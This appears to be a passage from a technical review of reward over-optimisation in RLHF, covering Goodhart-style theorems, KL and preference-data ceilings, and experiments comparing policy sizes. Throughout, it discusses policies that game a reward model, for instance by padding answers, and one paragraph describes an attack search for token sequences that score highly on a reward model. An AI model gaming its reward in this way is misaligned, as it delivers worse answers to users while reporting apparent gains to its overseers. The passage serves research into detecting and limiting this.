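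*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tuned a reward model to be pessimistic, so that it would no longer overrate responses outside its training data. With the ordinary reward model, PPO produced a much better policy with a KL penalty than without one, but with the pessimistic reward model, the policy trained without the penalty was better. This indirectly supports the explanation that overrated, unfamiliar responses cause the decline. However, pessimistic training may also lower the scores of familiar responses that the policy could exploit, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity.

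### Heavy-tailed error

Noise could also cause problems even if the kind of response doesn't change, provided a few errors are enormous. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning the probability of very large errors. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. A power law such as 1/t³ is heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

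Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Responses overrated by more than a million points then have a total probability of 10^(−18) under the initial policy. Now raise that probability to 10^(−5) and scale everything else down slightly to compensate. Average proxy reward rises by at least 10 points, since 10^(−5) times a million is 10. The KL distance is about

10^(−5) × log(10^(−5) / 10^(−18)) = 0.0003 nats

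Only one response in 100,000 has changed, so average quality is practically the same as before. In general, giving probability c/t to errors above t adds at least c to the average reward and requires a KL divergence of about (c/t)·log(c / (t·P(Z > t))). For a heavy-tailed error, this divergence goes to zero as t grows. With an exponential tail, e^(−t), the same 10-point gain would require about 10 nats at any large t, and with a normal tail it would require more as t grows.

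Kwa and colleagues prove the corresponding result for language models. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the initial policy, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the initial policy. If true quality is light-tailed, those policies are no better than the initial one. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. No KL budget, however small, guarantees that such a reward model won't be exploited.

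The theorem shows that these policies exist but does not show that training would find them. A run that samples a few million responses would almost certainly never generate one with a probability of 10^(−18), and so could not reinforce it. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and note that a bounded reward would prevent the problem.

Another possible remedy is to change the penalty. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare responses much more severely. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average squared probability ratio. In the example above, it is about 18 nats, while KL is 0.0003. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the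 gain in reward when the reward's tail falls like exp(−t^θ). Such tails are heavy when θ is below 1, though lighter than a power law. Their experiments used artificially heavy-tailed rewards and deliberate attacks on the reward model, so they don't show that ordinary reward models need this protection.

When the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's true quality instead rises without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed towards zero, provided quality has no upper bound. They also study keeping only responses that score above a threshold. As the threshold rises, average quality grows without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent. If the error has a much heavier tail than quality does, average quality eventually returns to its starting value, because nearly all the highest scores come from huge errors on ordinary responses.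 *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds that normally distributed error does little harm, while power-law error with a heavier tail than the goal makes proxy and goal negatively correlated among the top scores.

Independent heavy-tailed error could therefore make quality rise and then fall, but not below its starting level. If the error has the same distribution for good and bad responses, a better response is always at least as likely as a worse one to score above any given threshold, so the responses above the threshold can't be worse on average than the responses as a whole. The same argument applies to best-of-n and the exact optimum under a KL penalty, because both give more weight to higher scores. But in the summarisation experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, the most heavily optimised summaries were worse than those of the initial policy.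 This suggests that the errors depended on quality, but doesn't prove it, because reinforcement learning can also change responses in ways unrelated to their scores.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

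Because random sampling gives little information about very rare events, they also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method designed to attack language models. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's ordinary output, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340, so the model would almost never write it. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the chat model and would gain less than 0.03 points of reward. Ordinary selection would gain far more at that distance.

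These tests make catastrophic Goodhart look unlikely for these two models, but they have limits. Kwa and colleagues measured the tail of the whole reward and inferred from it that the error was probably light-tailed too. They could search only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Results from two open models from 2024 or earlier also don't show how the errors of other reward models behave, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors of OpenAI's may have been heavy-tailed.

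### Errors that depend on quality

If reward models are light-tailed and their errors are independent of quality, the theorems rule out a decline, yet Gao and colleagues measured one. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption is probably false. It is hard to believe for response length, because padding an answer raises the reward model's error and lowers the answer's quality. A policy that learns to pad will therefore earn higher reward for worse answers.

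One might hope that a weaker assumption would do, for example that the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample. True quality is normal with variance 1. For mediocre responses, with quality between −1 and 1, the error is normal with variance 4. For all other responses the error is zero. Without selection, average quality is 0. Among responses that score above 1, it is 0.74. Among those that score above 3, about the top 5%, it has dropped to 0.34, because 97% of them are mediocre responses that the reward model overrates. (Average quality later climbs slowly towards 1, since selection favours the best of the mediocre responses. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, which is a slip, but quality stays bounded either way, whereas under independence it would grow forever.)

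Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found a similar effect for questions with right and wrong answers. Best-of-n gives a right answer only if the best-scoring right answer beats the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores, with a higher mean for right answers (μ_c > μ_w) but a wider spread for wrong ones (σ_w > σ_c). The higher mean decides most contests when n is small. With many samples the extremes matter more, and the group with the wider spread wins. Accuracy first rises and then falls, eventually to zero, although every distribution involved is light-tailed. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

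n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

If right answers score 1 point higher on average and the standard deviations differ by 0.25, n* is about 3,000. If they differ by 0.4, n* is only 23. The formula gives the crossover, not the exact peak in accuracy, and it ignores the proportion of right answers. It still gives a definite prediction, which an experimenter can test by labelling a sample of answers and measuring the mean and standard deviation of the scores for right and wrong answers. Yano and colleagues report that real reward-model scores were consistent with the theory.

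Heavy-tailed error can also do much more harm when it depends on quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors tend to accompany low quality, and show that selection then drives quality to its minimum instead of back to the starting level. In their example, quality falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. The weight of the tail is therefore a poor measure of danger unless we also know which responses have the large errors.

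### Features missing from the reward

The models so far treat the error as random. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) instead assume that people care about several attributes of the world, that the proxy measures some of these perfectly and ignores the rest, and that limited resources force trade-offs among the attributes. Their example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the objective.

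In that example, overall quality is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the system starts with the two measured attributes at 1 each and the two ignored ones at 7 each, for a total of 16. Optimisation raises the measured pair at the expense of the ignored pair, so proxy reward rises throughout. Total quality also rises at first, because a small reduction in the ignored attributes allows a large increase in the measured ones. It peaks at 20, when all four attributes equal 5. After that, the ignored attributes lose more than the measured ones gain, so the total falls. When the ignored pair reaches 0, the measured pair is at 7.07 each and the total is 14.1, which is below the starting value.

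Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the gain in quality per unit of resource spent on it. Quality starts to fall when the sensitivity of the measured attributes drops below that of the ignored ones, so where quality peaks depends on the starting point. If the system had started with all four attributes at 5, optimisation would have lowered quality immediately.

They prove that if optimisation converges, it leaves every ignored attribute at its minimum. Under somewhat stronger conditions, total quality falls without limit. This requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one ignored attribute can fall very low. The result does not depend on the optimisation algorithm. They also prove that small improvements in the proxy do improve overall quality if the proxy contains the attributes with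 the highest sensitivity at the start and the optimiser does not waste resources. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a comparable pair of results for a more abstract agent, and calls the benefit of limited optimisation "Goldilocks' Law".

For a reward model, the ignored attribute might be factual accuracy, and the measured ones tone and apparent completeness. The limited resource could be answer length. Gao and colleagues mention this kind of failure under extremal Goodhart, and observe that the toy curves of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell look very similar to their own. But the two explanations differ on whether more data would help. If the reward model's training data merely had too few examples of some kinds of response, adding more should help. If annotators can't tell whether an answer is accurate, more comparisons from the same annotators will not train the reward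 model to measure accuracy.

Real reward models rarely omit an attribute completely, so the theorem about unlimited loss probably overstates the danger. In the gold-model experiments, the proxies could in principle have learned everything the gold model rewarded, since both took only the text as input. Small proxies may still have failed to learn features that larger ones learned, which would be consistent with b falling as reward models grew.

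### A geometric account

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the decline without relying on noise or missing attributes. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. In a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in that space. Optimisation moves in the direction of the proxy until it reaches a face, then continues along that face. If the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, movement through the interior increases both. At a face, the direction of movement changes, and continuing in the new direction can reduce the true reward.

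An example with one prompt and three possible responses shows how true reward can rise and then fall as a policy optimises the proxy. The bad response has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 0, the good response has a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 3, and the flashy response has a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of 1. The policy starts by choosing each a third of the time, for an average true reward of 1.33. Moving straight in the direction of the proxy takes probability from the bad response and gives most of it to the flashy one and a little to the good one. True reward peaks at 1.8 when the bad response reaches zero probability, with the good response at 0.4 and the flashy one at 0.6. After that, the policy can only raise the proxy by replacing good responses with flashy ones, which lowers the true reward to 1.

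The angle between the two rewards in this example is 60 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues show that a smaller angle makes a decline less likely, and they derive a stopping rule that requires an upper bound, θ, on the angle. The rule stops training once the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin(θ) times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the example, this threshold is 1.87. The proxy rises by 2.16 per unit of distance on the first stretch and by 0.71 on the second, so the rule stops the policy at the corner, which is the best point on its path.

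Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, with randomly generated rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every decline but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall, even though many would have kept rising. The 19.3% depends on which environments and rewards they sampled, so it isn't an estimate of how often RLHF goes wrong.

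A small angle between the proxy and the true reward can still lead to a large loss. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy gives a slight reward for reaching an intermediate step that is useful only as a means. The best policy for that proxy stays at the intermediate step forever, because the small tilt in the reward makes a different corner of the solid the highest point.

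Nobody can calculate these angles and faces for a language model, because it has far too many possible responses. A language model also never quite reaches a face, because it gives every response some probability. The true reward can still decline without the policy reaching a face. In the three-response example, the exact optimum under a KL penalty stays in the interior for every positive β. As β falls, the true reward rises smoothly to 1.54 at a β of about 1.7 and then falls towards 1. The KL-penalised policy starts shifting probability from good responses to flashy ones while it is still reducing the probability of bad ones, so its true reward peaks earlier and at a lower value.

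## Limits on the gain set by KL distance and preference data

Even a perfect reward model could improve a policy only so much at a given KL distance. Very good responses are rare under the initial policy, and making rare responses common costs KL. Suppose the gold rewards of the initial policy's responses to a prompt are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s. Then no policy at KL distance K can have an average gold reward above

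μ + s·√(2K)

With s = 1, the largest possible gain is 2 points at 2 nats and 4 points at 8 nats, so doubling that limit takes four times the KL.

### Deriving the ceiling

Aouad and colleagues prove this ceiling in a few lines from a standard result called the entropy inequality. For any two distributions P and Q and any function f,

average of f under P ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + log(average of e^f under Q)

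The inequality follows from the same reweighting argument as the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Multiplying each probability in Q by e^f and rescaling gives a new distribution. The KL divergence of P from this new distribution equals KL(P ‖ Q), minus the average of f under P, plus the logarithm on the right. KL divergence is never negative, so rearranging gives the inequality.

Now let P be the optimised policy and Q the initial one, and set f = t·(R − μ), where R is the gold reward and t is any positive number. The left side becomes t times the gain G, and the first term on the right is K. For a normal variable, the average of e^(t(R − μ)) is e^(t²s²/2), so the second term is t²s²/2. Dividing by t gives

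G ≤ K/t + t·s²/2

This holds for every positive t, so the t that minimises the right-hand side gives the tightest limit. With K = 8 and s = 1, t = 1 gives a limit of 8.5, t = 8 gives 5, and t = 4 gives 4. In general the best choice is t = √(2K)/s, which makes both terms equal to s·√(K/2) and the limit equal to their sum, s·√(2K).

The proof makes no assumption about how the policy was derived from the initial one, so the ceiling applies to PPO, best-of-n and any other method. It also applies to a policy trained against a flawed proxy, though such a policy will usually end up well below it.

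Reweighting a normal reward distribution by exp(R/β) gives a policy that reaches the ceiling exactly. It raises the mean by s²/β and leaves the standard deviation s unchanged. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation is the squared difference in their means divided by 2s², so this policy gains G with a KL divergence of G²/(2s²) nats, the least the ceiling allows. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive this as a special case of an exact formula for any reward distribution. By that formula, the optimal policy's gain in the reward it optimises, under a KL penalty β, is β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions.

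The ceiling also constrains the equations that Gao and colleagues fitted to gold reward. As a function of d, the square root of KL, the ceiling is a straight line with slope 1.41·s, so the constant a in their best-of-n equation can be at most 1.41·s. The slope of their RL equation becomes infinite as d approaches zero, so that equation must exceed the ceiling at small distances, which is another reason not to use it there.

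### Checking the ceiling against best-of-n

Best-of-n with the gold reward itself as the selector makes a convenient test, because both its KL distance and its expected gain are known. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an integral for the expected value at each rank in a sorted sample of normal draws. For the largest of n draws it is

∫ x · n·Φ(x)^(n−1) · φ(x) dx

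where φ is the standard normal density, Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x, and n·Φ(x)^(n−1) is the same factor that gave the KL formula for best-of-n.

| n | KL (nats) | Ceiling on the gain, in units of s | Expected gain of best-of-n, in units of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.67 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 4.47 | 4.27 |

At n = 1,000 the ceiling is about 3.4 s and best-of-n gains about 3.2 s, or 94% of it. This share rises slowly with n, from 91% at n = 2. If gold rewards are close to normally distributed, a better algorithm could add only a few per cent to best-of-n's gain at the same KL distance, though it could still save a great deal of computation.

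### When gold rewards are not normally distributed

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves a limit of the same form under a weaker assumption. The reward only has to be sub-Gaussian, meaning that the average of e^(t(R − μ)) is at most e^(t²σ²/2) for some σ and every t. The proof above needs only this bound. But σ can be larger than the standard deviation, so for some distributions the guaranteed limit is higher than s·√(2K).

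Mroueh points out that the ceiling can rise only if the reward has a fatter tail under the initial policy. If the tail is closer to exponential, the ceiling gains a term proportional to K. For best-of-n, Zhang and colleagues show that the expected maximum grows like (log n)^(1/θ) when the tail falls like exp(−t^θ), compared with √(log n) for normal rewards. Going from a thousand samples to a million raises the expected maximum by half if rewards are normal, but more than triples it if θ = 1/2. With the heaviest tails there is no ceiling, as in the catastrophic case of Kwa and colleagues.

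If a reward has a fixed maximum, the gain stops growing once the policy reaches it, although s·√(2K) keeps growing with K. For example, a policy that answers 90% of questions correctly can discard all its wrong answers at a KL distance of only 0.1 nats. This raises its accuracy by 10 percentage points, the most possible.

A developer can also avoid assuming any particular shape. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gain in any reward of interest, after optimal training against a possibly different reward r, equals a covariance under the initial policy:

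gain in gold reward = Cov(gold reward, exp(r/β) / average of exp(r/β))

Estimating this requires no training, only responses from the initial policy scored by both reward models. In their tests, which used a single reward model for both roles, the estimate usually stabilised with fewer than a thousand responses per prompt. It stabilised more slowly for small β, because a few high-scoring responses then get most of the weight in the estimate.

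### How much gain M comparisons can support

A large KL budget helps little if the preference data cannot show which rare responses deserve more probability. Aouad and colleagues asked how much gain M comparisons can support under any method of turning them into a reward model.

They imagine a large universe of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from the same normal distribution with standard deviation s. A prompt makes some of these responses admissible as answers, each with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs, chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompts to come. The policy then has the comparisons and a prompt, and picks an admissible response. Compared with an initial policy that ignores quality, its gain is at most

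s·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The K in this formula comes from the entropy inequality. The data limit is proved differently. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so on average at most 2pM of the compared responses are admissible for a given prompt. The data carry no information about any other response, so choosing one yields the average reward μ. Even if the policy had access to the exact gold reward of every compared response, it could do no better than choose the best admissible one, or an uncompared response if all of them were below μ. The expected gain from that choice is at most s·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

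Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come fairly close to this limit. They take √(2M) responses and have annotators compare every pair, which uses about M comparisons and produces a complete ranking. The policy then draws a random group of admissible ranked responses, as large as its KL budget allows, and picks the highest-ranked. When both budgets are large, its gain approaches s·√(2·min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Because log √M is half of log M, the two data limits differ by a factor of about 1.4 for large M. The theory therefore determines how the gain grows with data but not its exact size. Noisy labels do not change the form of the result, because with enough comparisons the noise averages out in each response's share of wins.

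On this account, the useful KL budget grows only as log M, so ten times as much data justifies just 2.3 more nats. This assumes that all the KL goes into selecting better responses. Much of PPO's KL comes from changes that don't affect quality, so a developer couldn't simply set a PPO run's KL budget to log M.

How much extra data raises the ceiling depends on p, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a stylised measure of how well preference data generalises from one prompt to another. At p = 1, every compared response is a possible answer to every prompt, so all the data help for each prompt. At p = 0.001, only one compared response in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt. The table shows the data limit, in units of s, for the smallest and largest datasets in their experiments.

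| p | Limit with 600 comparisons | Limit with 300,000 comparisons | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.77 | 5.16 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 2.26 | 4.17 | 84% |
| 0.001 | 1.26 | 3.58 | 185% |

When p = 1, collecting 500 times as many comparisons raises the ceiling by only 37%. This figure is illustrative, since nobody has measured p for a real dataset and the answers to real prompts aren't drawn at random from a common pool. When data transfer poorly, the first comparisons achieve little and leave more for later ones to add.

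### Testing the dependence on data

Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold reward model. The initial policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. About a third of the prompts were about coding. The gold model labelled 300 pairs of responses per prompt, and the team trained proxy reward models with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

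They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n for values of n up to 8,192 (about 8 nats), and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached. To these peaks they fitted curves of the form a + b·f(M). For the 0.6B proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, the candidates for f(M) fitted as follows, where an R² of 1 would be a perfect fit:

| f(M) | R² |
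|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The predicted form also fitted well for the larger proxies, with an R² of 0.989 at 1.7B and 0.972 at 4B. When the team drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them, R² fell to between 0.947 and 0.963 for the two smaller proxies. The team also replaced best-of-n with an idealised version of RL with a KL penalty, exponential reweighting of the same 8,192 responses, and the results barely changed.

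These fits are good evidence that returns to data diminish roughly logarithmically, but much weaker evidence for the square root. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a plot of √(log M) against log M departs from a straight line by only about 4% of its total rise, so the two forms are hard to tell apart. Plain log M fitted slightly better for the 0.6B proxy with noisy labels, but statistical tests favoured the square root for both larger proxies with noiseless labels. Because the constants a and b were fitted freely, the experiment tested the shape of the curve and not the predicted size of the gain.

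The p = 1 data limit does not explain the measured peaks. At p = 1, the data limit would exceed the 8-nat KL limit beyond about 1,500 comparisons, so KL would be the tighter constraint. Yet the peaks kept rising with M up to 300,000. Either p was effectively much smaller, or the proxies learned far less from their data than an ideal method would.

The experiment also increased the number of prompts along with the number of comparisons. Every prompt in the training set contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. Some of the benefit credited to more comparisons may have come from more varied prompts. A developer therefore can't tell from this experiment whether to buy more labels on existing prompts or labels on new ones.

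The gold scores were also not normally distributed. For all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the scores had a longer tail on the low side, most strongly for a creative-writing prompt. If the high side is correspondingly short, real gains at large KL will probably be smaller than a normal distribution with the same spread would allow.

They did not fit a curve to the KL distance at which gold reward peaked, so only the theory supports the claim that the useful budget grows like log M. The related claim about peak reward does have experimental support. They also used only one policy and did not train it, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about larger policies or policies trained with RL.

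### Why these limits don't explain the decline

When the ceiling on gold reward stops rising, gold reward itself can level off or fall. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, it levels off. Their ideal proxy scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so a response that nobody compared gets an average score instead of one that is high by chance. Any policy built from the data then has the same expected gold reward as expected proxy reward. Optimisation therefore can't raise one while lowering the other, and KL beyond the useful budget neither raises nor lowers gold reward. Aouad and colleagues warn that a budget growing faster than log(pM) risks over-optimisation, but that risk comes from the errors of real reward models, which their theorem leaves out.

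Mroueh obtains a decline by adding an assumption about those errors. If the proxy overrates responses by an amount that grows at least in proportion to KL distance, the limit on the gain in gold reward becomes

σ·√(2K) − δ·K*

Here δ measures how fast the overrating grows, and K* is the KL distance of the policy that would be optimal for the gold reward under the same penalty. If K* is close to K, this expression has the same form as the best-of-n equation of Gao and colleagues, a·d − b·d². However, the downward bend comes directly from the assumption that overrating grows with KL. The Goodhart accounts are attempts to explain why it would.

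If a proxy's error never exceeds ε in either direction, the gain in proxy reward can exceed the gain in gold reward by at most 2ε. Gold reward might still fall for a while, but it can keep falling as proxy reward rises without limit only if the proxy's errors keep growing.

### The spread of quality among a policy's responses

Both the KL limit and the data limit are proportional to s, so a policy whose responses vary less in quality can gain less at the same KL distance. The minimum KL for a gain of G is G²/(2s²), which quadruples each time s halves. The last column below gives approximately how many samples best-of-n would need to gain 1 point if it could select by gold reward.

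| s | Minimum KL for a gain of 1 point | Samples needed by best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 nats | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 nats | 27 |
| 0.25 | 8 nats | about 19,000 |

Collecting more data would be a poor way to make up for a narrow spread. At p = 1, a 27% smaller s would cancel the entire increase in the data limit from using 500 times as many comparisons.

This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result. Mroueh ran no experiments, and Aouad and colleagues did not compare policies with different spreads. Whether larger policies have a smaller spread is a separate empirical question.

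Under light optimisation, the gain is still about s·√(2K) when the reward is light-tailed but not normally distributed. When β is large, the exact formulas of Monteiro Paes and colleagues reduce to a gain of about s²/β and a KL of about s²/(2β²) for any light-tailed reward, and eliminating β gives this result. The shape of the distribution starts to matter only as the policy moves further from its starting point, because the gain then depends increasingly on how good the rarest responses are.

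The relevant spread is among responses to the same prompt. A policy that answers easy questions well and hard ones badly may have widely varying scores overall, but if all its answers to any one question are equally good, optimisation has no better answers to select. When s differs between prompts, the ceiling on the average gain is calculated from the root mean square of s across prompts.

An imperfect proxy lowers the attainable gain further. If proxy and gold reward are jointly normal with correlation ρ among the responses to a prompt, the optimal policy for the proxy gains

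ρ·s·√(2K)

in gold reward. With equal variances of quality and independent error, ρ is 0.71 and the gain is 1.0·s per unit of d. That is slightly more than best-of-n gains under the same noise. When two policies gain different amounts from the same reward model at the same KL distance, an experimenter should therefore measure ρ as well as s. The reward model may be worse at ranking one policy's responses than the other's.

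A smaller s limits how much a policy can improve, but the policy may still reach a higher final reward if it starts with a higher one. Suppose one policy starts at a gold reward of 0 with s = 1 and another starts at 1 with s = 0.5. At 2 nats, the first can gain up to 2 points and the second up to 1, so both can reach 2. Below 2 nats, the second policy has the higher maximum reward, even though it can gain less.

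## Measured gains from RLHF at different policy sizes

Two studies have directly measured how much a policy gains from RLHF when only its size changes, and in both, the larger policies gained less. Gao and colleagues compared two GPT-3 policies by tracking gold reward against KL distance. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared the benchmark accuracy of GLM policies of up to 200 billion parameters. The two results support different conclusions because only Gao and colleagues also recorded the KL distance at which quality peaked and the gap between proxy and gold reward.

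### Two GPT-3 policies compared by gold reward

Gao and colleagues kept the proxy reward model at 12 million parameters and optimised two policies against it, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. They used best-of-n and PPO, and scored the results with their usual gold model. They then repeated the PPO runs with a 3-billion-parameter proxy and saw similar results.

The 6B policy started with a higher gold reward than the smaller policy but improved less from start to peak. The difference was clearest under best-of-n. Gao and colleagues plotted the curves without stating the gains as numbers, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

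The two policies had 100 and 500 times as many parameters as the 12M proxy. The 3B proxy was more than twice the size of the smaller policy and half the size of the larger one, but repeating the experiment with it gave a similar pattern. A policy apparently doesn't have to be far larger than its reward model for the gain to shrink.

Both policies peaked at almost the same KL distance and had almost the same proxy-gold gap, which Gao and colleagues treat as a measure of how far a policy exploits the reward model. They concluded from these two results that the larger policy did not over-optimise more.

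An equal peak distance has a consequence for the whole curve. In the RL equation, the distance at which gold reward peaks depends only on the ratio a/b, so two policies that peak at the same distance have the same ratio. The peak gold reward is b·d, so the policy that gains less must have a smaller b, and its a must be smaller by the same factor. If the equation fits both policies, the 6B policy's gain is therefore a fixed fraction of the 1.2B policy's gain at every KL distance, on the way up and on the way down. The best-of-n equation gives the same result. (A narrower spread of quality among the larger policy's responses could scale the curve down like this, but Gao and colleagues did not report the spread.)

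The equal gap also implies that the 6B policy gained less proxy reward. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the 1.2B policy gains 1.6 points of proxy reward and 1.0 of gold reward, while the 6B policy gains 1.3 and 0.7. The gap is 0.6 in both cases, but that is 38% of the 1.2B policy's proxy gain and 46% of the 6B policy's. The finding that larger policies don't over-optimise more therefore applies to the absolute gap. As a share of proxy gain, the gap would be somewhat larger for the larger policy.

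The 6B policy also had a lower KL distance than the 1.2B policy after the same number of PPO steps, although a larger policy might have been able to learn more from each step. Comparing the two after a fixed number of steps would therefore mix the 6B policy's smaller gain at a given KL distance with the effect of its lower KL distance. Comparing each policy at its peak avoids this problem, as does using best-of-n, where the KL distance depends only on n.

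Gao and colleagues call this part of their work a brief exploration. They tested only two policy sizes, so they could not have seen a trend level off or reverse, and they list a more detailed study of policy size as future work. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, no more than the larger policy, so it may have missed some improvements in that policy's best answers. They also specify only that the reward model's *size* stayed constant. If both policies were optimised against a proxy trained on the 1.2B policy's responses, the 6B policy's answers would have differed more from the proxy's training data, which could by itself have reduced the larger policy's gain.

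### GLM policies from 9B to 200B compared on benchmarks

Hou and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, used the open model GLM4-9B and larger GLM models with about 32 and 200 billion parameters. For general chat, they trained each reward model on preference comparisons with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. They also trained the same model to predict whether answers were correct on tasks with definite answers, such as mathematics and programming. The responses in its training data came from GLM4-9B-chat and larger GLM models, so the larger policies' answers probably resembled those it was trained on.

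The team trained the policies with a KL penalty and sampled several responses to each prompt. They rescaled the rewards for each prompt's responses to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A policy whose responses score nearly alike therefore gets as strong a training signal as one whose scores vary widely, though more of the first policy's signal is likely to be noise.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou et al., 2024) tested the effect of policy size by changing only the policy and keeping the reward model and training procedure fixed. Gains were averaged over three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). With a 32B reward model, the average gain fell from 4.4% for the 9B policy to 1.9% for the 200B policy. Gains also shrank as the policy grew with a 200B reward model, so the trend remained even when the reward model was as large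 as the largest policy.

These percentages appear to be percentage points. RLHF using PPO, with the 32B reward model and four responses per prompt, raised the 9B policy's score from 48.2 to 53.5 on MATH, from 21.0 to 24.3 on LiveCodeBench and from 27.8 to 32.6 on GPQA, an average gain of 4.5 points. Hou and colleagues call the trend inverse scaling, a term that usually means larger models perform worse. Here it refers to smaller gains, and a 200B policy that gains less than half as much as a 9B one can still score far higher after RLHF.

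The 2.5-point difference is not large compared with the noise in such tests. GPQA's main set has 448 questions, so a score near 30% has a standard error of about 2 points. Averaging over three benchmarks reduces the noise, and the decline appeared with both reward models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, though the exact ratio between the gains is less certain.

A small gain on a benchmark can have several causes. The policy may have been trained past its peak and lost some of its earlier improvement. It may have had little left to gain on that test. Or it may not have moved far enough from its starting point, which is plausible here because Gao and colleagues' larger policy moved more slowly under PPO. Hou and colleagues did not plot gold reward against KL for each policy size, so their result does not show whether the cause was over-optimisation, a ceiling or slow training.

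Hou and colleagues do not give the 200B policy's starting score, which makes the two gains harder to compare. The 9B policy began with an average of 32.3% on the three benchmarks, so its gain of 4.4 points removed about 6.5% of its errors. The 200B policy's gain of 1.9 points would have removed the same share only if it had started at about 71%, a very high average for a 2024 model on tests that included GPQA. The larger policy therefore probably also removed a smaller share of its errors, but this relies on a guess about its starting score.

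### Diminishing returns within a single policy size

Hou and colleagues also found that gains diminished when they kept the policy at 9B and increased other factors. In one experiment, they collected more than 200,000 prompts and tested the policy repeatedly during PPO. The training reward climbed steadily, but accuracy on MATH and LiveCodeBench rose quickly at first and then only marginally.

This resembles the plateau in gold reward that Wang, Du and colleagues saw in their runs with a KL penalty. It also makes slow training a less likely explanation for the policy-size result, because longer runs would have added little if the larger policies levelled off as early as the 9B policy did.

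Sampling more responses per prompt had a similar effect. Hou and colleagues tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 responses, increasing the batch size in proportion to keep the number of updates the same. Most of the improvement came between 1 and 4 responses. On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality in Chinese, scores dropped significantly at 16. They recommend 4 or 8 as an efficient choice.

A larger reward model helped only modestly. The following table shows the 9B policy's average gain on MATH, LiveCodeBench and GPQA, calculated from Hou and colleagues' reported scores.

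| Reward model | Responses per prompt | Gain with PPO (points) | Gain with GRPO (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 4 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 9B | 16 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 32B | 4 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 32B | 16 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

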